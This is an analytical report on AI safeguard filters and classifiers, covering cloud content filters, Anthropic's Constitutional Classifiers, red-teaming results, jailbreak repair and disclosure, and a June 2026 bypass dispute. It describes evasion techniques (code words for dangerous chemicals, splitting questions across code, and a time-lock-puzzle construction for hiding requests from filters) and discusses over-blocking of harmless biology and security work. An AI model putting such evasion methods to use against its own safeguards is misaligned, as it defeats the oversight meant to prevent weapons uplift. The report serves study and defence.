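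The study is the most useful independent evidence here, but it doesn't measure protection against the threats in safety frameworks. None of its eight fields is CBRN, and its cybersecurity examples include both ordinary phishing and more serious attacks. One of the participating organisations, Virtue AI, is a guardrail company. The products may have changed since 2025. Amazon updates the models behind its filter automatically, and Microsoft could have improved its classifiers, although it still has the same four categories of harm.

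The results on deliberate attacks are more worrying for a capability threshold. Kang and colleagues found that most of the guardrails remained vulnerable to prompts optimised to defeat them, though they held up better on the most severe harms. Google Cloud's documentation describes its own adjustable filters as robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. An attacker who persuades the model to cooperate must still get past the filter, but independence doesn't prevent the attacker from targeting the filter as well. The study did not test Google's cloud filters.

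Amazon says Bedrock Guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. This is a best-case figure, and Amazon's announcement gives no false-positive rate. The figure is also hard to compare with the results above, which cover only text.

Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy may differ in others. *POLY-GUARD* doesn't settle how much this matters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) starts to examine it by testing safeguards, including the Azure filter and Model Armor, on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The researchers had to convert Azure's eight-point scores and Model Armor's four levels to a common scale, which shows how hard it is to compare a "medium" setting on one cloud with "medium" on another.

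### Why customers need to loosen filters

Some customers have good reasons to change the defaults. Microsoft rates images of autopsies and crime scenes as medium-severity violence. It gives the same rating to text that refers to genocide or a known mass shooting, even if the writer doesn't endorse the violence. With the default threshold, the filter could block a hospital pathologist's images or a police force's summary of a shooting.

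Stricter settings can harm the people a service is trying to help. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's death and asks for advice. The default setting lets this through, but the strictest one would block it. Filters can also block legitimate work at a security company, where staff may need a model to analyse the phishing emails or malicious prompts that a filter is designed to catch.

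Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends against using the most sensitive setting for general categories such as hate speech, because that setting blocks too much harmless content. It suggests that customers start with a setting that flags only near-certain violations and tighten it if needed.

This strongly supports adjustable filters, but not adjustable protections against catastrophic weapons. A pathologist can need to process autopsy images without needing instructions for spreading a disease. But a broad category can force a customer to allow both kinds of content. At Microsoft's medium level, the violence category includes both historical references to genocide and instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. A police force that raises the threshold to high to read about past shootings also stops blocking those instructions, and it needs no approval to do so. Narrower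 categories would let Microsoft relax one restriction without the other.

### Whether an optional filter can be a required safeguard

The hardest of the six tests for these filters to pass is that nobody should be able to switch off a control unless an equivalent one replaces it. Bedrock's filter and Google's adjustable filters fail because they are optional. Microsoft comes closer by requiring approval to switch its filters off, but it lets any customer loosen the thresholds.

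Central enforcement does not stop an attacker who controls the organisation's account, because that attacker is also the administrator who decides what to enforce. An honest company's strict settings do not restrict someone who opens a separate account with the same host. A developer assessing risk therefore has to consider the least protected way of reaching the model, not the settings of a typical customer.

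The filters also do poorly on the test of detecting patterns. Model Armor evaluates each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history. Foundry applies its harm categories to the latest user message. Reviewing logs could help detect patterns, but Bedrock's logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, so a customer might have no logs to review.

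Amazon and Google differ in whether they update filters already in use. Amazon automatically updates Bedrock's filter models to counter new kinds of attack, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Google doesn't update the adjustable Gemini filters for model versions it has already released. If someone found a serious weakness in those filters, the customer would have to move to a newer model or add another safeguard, unless Google made an exception.

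Configurable settings also make testing harder. A host can test its defaults thoroughly and still know little about the protection on a particular customer's service, where the thresholds may differ or the filter may only annotate content rather than block it. Amazon advises customers to keep testing their own guardrails. This is reasonable for a business protecting its reputation, but a malicious customer has no reason to run those tests, so a developer cannot base a safety case on them.

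An optional filter could count towards a required safeguard if the developer made a dangerous model available only through one company's product and the host locked the filter so that the company could not change it. The filter would then apply to everyone with access to the model, and red-teamers could test the exact settings in use. The developer would still need evidence that the filter stopped the threat in question.

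Hosts can already lock a filter, as Google does for CSAM on both Gemini and Model Armor while letting customers turn off the filters for hate speech and dangerous content. Locking a general filter would stop customers from weakening it, but would not expand what it detects. Even if Microsoft locked its violence filter at the strictest setting for every customer, a technical question about a weapon would still get through if the classifier rated it safe.

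## Classifiers trained on a specific threat

A threat-specific classifier is a smaller AI model that a developer trains to detect one narrow danger, such as help with biological weapons. It is meant to catch the technical questions that a general content filter misses. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example, and the company now relies on such classifiers to offer its most capable model to the public.

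### How Anthropic builds and runs them

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the original method, which has six steps.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and common medicines but prohibit help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier would block far more harmless chemistry.
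2. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions that cover both lists and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, and staff add ordinary harmless text from contractors.
4. Staff fine-tune a language model on these examples to judge prompts. They also train it to block prompts that set up a secret code, because a coded answer could look harmless to the next check.
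5. They fine-tune a second model to judge answers while the main model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or part of one, this classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
6. The live service blocks a prompt that scores above one threshold and stops an answer midway if it scores above another.

The output classifier has to judge a whole answer from its opening. In training, its estimate after every token is compared with the label for the full text. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this quantity:

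L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including this term helps the model keep its general language ability. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches live use, where one high score ends the answer.

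Stopping an answer midway works only if the surrounding software cuts off the output as soon as the classifier flags it. In the first red-teaming exercise, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Refusal training with and without classifiers

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by running a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that the helpful-only model typically gave.

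| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Refusal-trained model | 14% |
| Refusal-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The helpful-only rate is low for a model without safeguards. The researchers think this is because attackers often altered a question so much that even a helpful-only model's answer no longer matched the original one. Refusal training lowered the rate by only two percentage points, and the classifiers removed nearly all of the rest.

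This is strong evidence that classifiers can compensate for weak refusals, but weaker evidence that they can replace refusals, because the comparison does not include a helpful-only model behind classifiers. Refusal training had only a small effect, which suggests that removing it would have made little difference against these attacks, though the training may still stop people who ask plainly. The rates are also averages over all attempts, whereas a persistent attacker can keep only the attempts that work.

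A separate automated test used jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons information, including some types absent from the classifiers' training data. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, so the baseline success rate was much higher. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the refusal-trained model and less than 5% once classifiers were added.

In the human exercise, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively participated. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers.

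The most successful attackers reworded dangerous questions as harmless ones or drew out very long answers that scored points with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these attackers had mostly exploited the grading, not the classifiers. That may be true of the long answers, but the rewording is harder to dismiss, because they concede that their grader had trouble distinguishing ordinary knowledge from information that would help someone make a weapon.

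The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, the one used in the automated test, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 2025 study therefore demonstrated resistance to human attackers on one system and tolerable increases in refusals and computation on another. In a later public challenge against chemical weapons classifiers, four people got answers to every question.

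### What the 2025 classifiers covered

A classifier must at least recognise a dangerous question that is asked plainly. Anthropic tested this, along with resistance to known jailbreaks, before it applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test | Content | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public questions that stand in for knowledge about weapons | 64.6% |
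| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Virology questions without some clearly hazardous material | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Prompts about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Transformed questions | 25 harmful biology questions, disguised in known ways to make 10,000 examples | 99.7% |

Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the first two tests. Both leave out the questions most directly useful for making a weapon, because publishing those would be dangerous. Much of what remains is legitimate virology, so a classifier that blocked all of it would also obstruct many scientists. A score of 65% or 72% shows that the classifier flags a large part of the subject, but not whether it blocks the right questions.

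The 100% result is more relevant to the capability threshold, though Anthropic designed both the trial and the classifier. The 99.7% result is encouraging for disguises Anthropic already knew about, but attackers can invent others.

### The successors of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers could exploit the fact that inputs and outputs were checked separately. An attacker might tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that an output classifier without access to that instruction would receive something like a recipe. Attackers also scattered the pieces of a question through a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble them.

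Anthropic's researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This made the code words much easier to spot but took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they arranged classifiers in a cascade, where a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

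The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe multiplies the main model's internal activations by learned weights, sums the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In an example based on Google's open-weight Gemma models, a small separate classifier needs about 20,000 times as many operations per token as a probe. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens stops a single odd word from triggering the probe.

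On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
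| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. The fall in cost is firmly established, but the gain in robustness is likely rather than certain, because red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first generation's rate, they would have found about four. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

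On these figures the successors meet the minimum robustness in Anthropic's 2026 policy.

Anthropic has since used the same arrangement in its products. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks every request to Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks, and a second model evaluates whatever the probe flags. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools, not just the user's latest message.

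OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic. A topic filter should be easier to build and check, but a biology question successfully disguised as something else might never reach OpenAI's second stage. Cunningham and colleagues give no performance figures for OpenAI's system. Google's fixed weapons protections for Gemini may also include classifiers, but Google doesn't say.

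### When almost every request is harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which ten are harmful, and its classifier blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will block about 5,000 harmless requests (999,990 × 0.005). If it catches all ten harmful requests, only about one block in 500 will be correct.

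At 0.05%, close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, the service would block about 500 harmless requests, and one block in 51 would be correct. This is a large improvement, but an operator who suspended accounts after a single block would still mostly punish innocent customers.

The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Someone who uses a model to write marketing copy may never trigger a biology classifier, while a virologist may trigger it every day. In one of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, retraining a classifier to resist new jailbreaks raised the share of graduate-level biology questions it wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. The overall rate of wrongful blocks can therefore be well below 1% even when the rate is one in five for the people who most need the model's scientific knowledge.

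### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the clearest case of platform guardrails serving as a required safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has strong classifiers, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners.

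Anthropic treats this model as having reached the CBRN threshold for known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, for novel weapons, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift without safeguards. The product that Anthropic considers safe for the public and the one that it restricts have the same weights.

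Fable 5 keeps the narrow classifiers that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added broader ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as for distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and developing frontier AI models. These last two activities could help competitors build equally powerful models without adequate safeguards.

When one of the broader classifiers flags a request, a weaker model can answer it instead. In June this fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps switch to it automatically and tell the user. Developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can turn the fallback on.

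Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5's classifiers route to it. Anthropic's tests support only the narrower claim that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers keep routing those tasks to Opus. An attacker who triggers the fallback still gets whatever help Opus gives, so the arrangement is only as safe as Opus and its own safeguards.

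The fallback also makes false positives less harmful. A nurse who asks a harmless biology question gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic can more easily set its classifiers cautiously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this caution a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security flaws in software, and some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

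The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a model to do only slightly more than it should. If the classifier blocks a wide range of harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, such a jailbreak may unlock only routine work. This argument is sensible for minor jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak would unlock the dangerous requests too.

Anthropic estimated at launch that the classifiers would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier system refused, because a session can contain many requests. In one set of cybersecurity tests, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress, though the tests didn't include attempts to evade them. More than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards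 one in a brief trial.

Anthropic at first made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company apologizing and calling this the wrong tradeoff. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests to keep them robust.

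### What the refusals still do

Fable 5's classifiers work alongside trained refusals. Fable and Mythos share weights, so a refusal trained into those weights would affect both. Anthropic therefore cannot train the model to refuse all advanced cybersecurity work if approved defenders need Mythos to do that work.

This suggests that trained refusals can cover requests that nobody should make, while classifiers can restrict work that is useful or dangerous depending on who does it. Tests of the next version are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models.

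Platform guardrails have therefore largely replaced model-level safeguards for work that can be either useful or dangerous, while supplementing those safeguards for plainly malicious requests. The Fable design does not test what would happen if the underlying model refused nothing.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because a broad classifier was quicker to build than a precise one. It estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable, by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions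 about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after withdrawing it in June, it added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. With Fable 5.1, it reduced interventions by an average of about 60% per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code to exploit them. A fall in interventions can therefore result from looser rules as well as from a more accurate classifier.

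The design was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one underlying model and said the cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to everyone. For most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

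Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the difference between their scores is a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For version 5.2, the gap on a related test of scientific work was 0.7 percentage points, small enough to be chance.

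## Jailbreaks and repairs

Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks for its classifiers. It still relies on them because it believes that finding a jailbreak takes a lot of skilled work, and that it can repair the weakness before an attacker has had weeks of help. Red-teaming results and the dispute over a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 provide a rough check on both beliefs.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

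Before applying its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an earlier set of classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader told them how each answer scored. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

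A method that worked on one question did not automatically work on the next. Participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. On the sixth question, they went through at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader, and a novice might not notice that an answer was wrong or incomplete.

Still, fifty hours isn't much for someone willing to spend months on a weapon. Skill looks like the bigger barrier, since about 99% of those who passed the first question never finished. But some of them may have lost interest, so the figure probably overstates the difficulty for a determined attacker.

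Besides warning that the smaller production classifiers might be less robust, Anthropic gives two other reasons not to apply these results directly to its products. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and an attacker might need only the easy ones. Classifiers were also unusual at the time, so attackers are likely to improve with practice.

Another test partly addresses the concern about smaller classifiers. Anthropic collected attacks from its bounty programme that had extracted substantial detail from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. The version it was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. But these were known attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

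### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Jailbreaks that get past a classifier often make the model less capable. Across the eight questions in the public challenge, passing answers earned about 69% of the points that a model without safeguards typically earned. The gap was widest on the sixth question, while on the second the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they might have got better answers with more effort.

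Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search tools, and another had a model without safeguards. The third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. This third group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

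This result is reassuring about one jailbreak, but Anthropic warns against assuming that others would degrade a model as much. The trial had eight people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

### From a report to a repair

Developers can often repair a classifier by training it on variations of the attack that beat it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on six families of jailbreak. For each family, they gave a language model a successful attack and had it write up to 1,000 similar ones for other harmful requests. They then retrained a classifier that screens prompts on these attacks and harmless text.

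The best of their five methods needed only one example from each family. It cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of versions altered to evade the defence by 93.6%. Much of the benefit came from the generated variations. Without them, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The method increased refusals of harmless requests only slightly.

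Anthropic tested the same idea on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, which it split in two by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also produced more false positives on advanced biology questions.

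The experiment shows that a repair can stop attacks it wasn't trained on if they resemble earlier ones, but not how attackers would respond to the repair, because the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern, that attackers who know how a company makes its repairs could design attacks around the process.

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. They caution that rapid repair may not be enough if a single answer could cause substantial harm.

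Outsiders may find the weakness first, and some have trouble reporting it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies required researchers reporting CBRN jailbreaks to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

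Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of attacks after a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has some interest in how companies treat outside testers. But the complaint about missing reporting channels is easy to check. The lack of channels is also hard to excuse, because being able to retrain a classifier in an afternoon helps little if nobody at the company reads the report.

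### One day in five to ten

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that an effective public universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Whether that holds depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. One new jailbreak every 50 days would be enough to reach one day in five if each repair took ten days, but if repairs took one day, it would take a new jailbreak every five days.

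A direct check would require a record of the days when such a jailbreak was public. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a record, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Government testers have found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the classifiers, before and after deployment. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would not have fixed the underlying weakness. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

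The estimate covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search, so these findings don't contradict it. Anthropic also gave the testers unprotected models, details of how the safeguards worked and direct access to the classifiers' scores, all of which ordinary attackers lack. But the findings weaken the argument that private jailbreaks are unlikely to matter. Anthropic had reasoned that an attacker would need to find one well before bounty hunters and other researchers did. A well-resourced team might manage that, and a weakness that requires a redesign could stay open for weeks or months. Anthropic's account doesn't include the testers' hours or success rates.

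The estimate also depends on the classifiers running. Anthropic said it would treat an outage that let harmful requests through as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak, and expected such outages to be rare. The gap on its contractor platforms lasted nearly a year, far longer than any repair time Anthropic had discussed, though it was not a public failure.

Later tests of Anthropic's public models are more favourable. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of one at more than $14,000. They broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. For Grok 4.5, they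 put the cost at $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 for cybersecurity alone.

A jailbreak may exist even if a search with a fixed budget doesn't find one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The evidence is compatible with Anthropic's estimate for its own classifiers but doesn't confirm it, and the estimate can't be extended to the whole industry. If an attack costs $58 to develop, an attacker doesn't need to wait for someone else to publish one.

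More recent models also differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker roughly even odds of at least one success in 50. That success might yield only one useful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak provides.

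### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, reported a way around the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next, based on sources from both sides. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take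 down Fable and Mythos.

At about 5:30 p.m. on 12 June, the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic could no longer give access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

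On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

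People close to the government saw a serious security failure. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. An official said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. If a model with that much hacking ability is fit for public release only because of its safeguards, any way around them deserves attention, even if the first result is modest.

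Anthropic considered it a minor bypass. Its tests showed that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The technique had reached only the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She said the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask, and the government's response was out of proportion.

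The evidence favours Anthropic's description of what the researchers obtained, but is less conclusive about what they could have obtained. If weaker models can match an output, that output gave an attacker little uplift, but the same technique might still have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe how extensively it tested the technique. Most of the technical detail also comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product.

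The repair shows a practical advantage of platform guardrails. Anthropic fixed the reported problem by training a classifier and describes no change to the underlying model. The suspension lasted almost 19 days, but this is a poor measure of how long the repair took, because the company was also negotiating with the government.

### A score for severity

The dispute was harder to settle because Anthropic, Amazon and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic responded in July with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has four criteria. The company had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos to organisations that defend software.

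| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
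| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

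A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it then. Today the same output would score zero, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

Under this rule, the June bypass as Anthropic describes it would score at or near level 0. That score is reasonable as a measure of immediate harm, but it barely reflects what the bypass reveals about the classifier, which was much of the government's concern. The score for a given jailbreak, like Microsoft's measure of uplift, will also fall as other companies release stronger models, even poorly safeguarded ones.

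A shared scale also does not settle who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because developers have an incentive to play down failures. They propose an independent body to receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs across companies. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to collect reports centrally, assess their severity and decide how to respond. Either arrangement might have led to a calmer decision in June, when Amazon took its concerns straight to senior officials.

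In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft. The system could give the industry a common score, but it was still a proposal when Ferreira wrote.

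### A theoretical limit on external filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no fast external filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For those models, no series of repairs can produce a fast external filter with no holes.

The main theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the filter runs much faster than the model, as a lightweight filter normally would, and can't see the model's weights while in use. Second, harmless prompts vary widely, as ordinary prompts do. Third, time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut for anyone but the person who made them. Cryptographers widely believe they exist but have not proved it.

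The proof describes an attacker and a specially constructed model:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has one write a harmless prompt, but supplies the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers. The prompt reads normally.
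3. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter could detect the hidden request by solving the puzzle, but it has to allow or block the prompt before it could finish. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A filter that allows nearly all harmless prompts will therefore allow nearly all prompts that hide a request this way.

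The puzzle is a calculation with large numbers. The attacker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The attacker can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short.

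Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. The attacker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and reaches the same answer from 2^4. Anyone could find primes this small from n, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so on an ordinary computer when the primes are very large.

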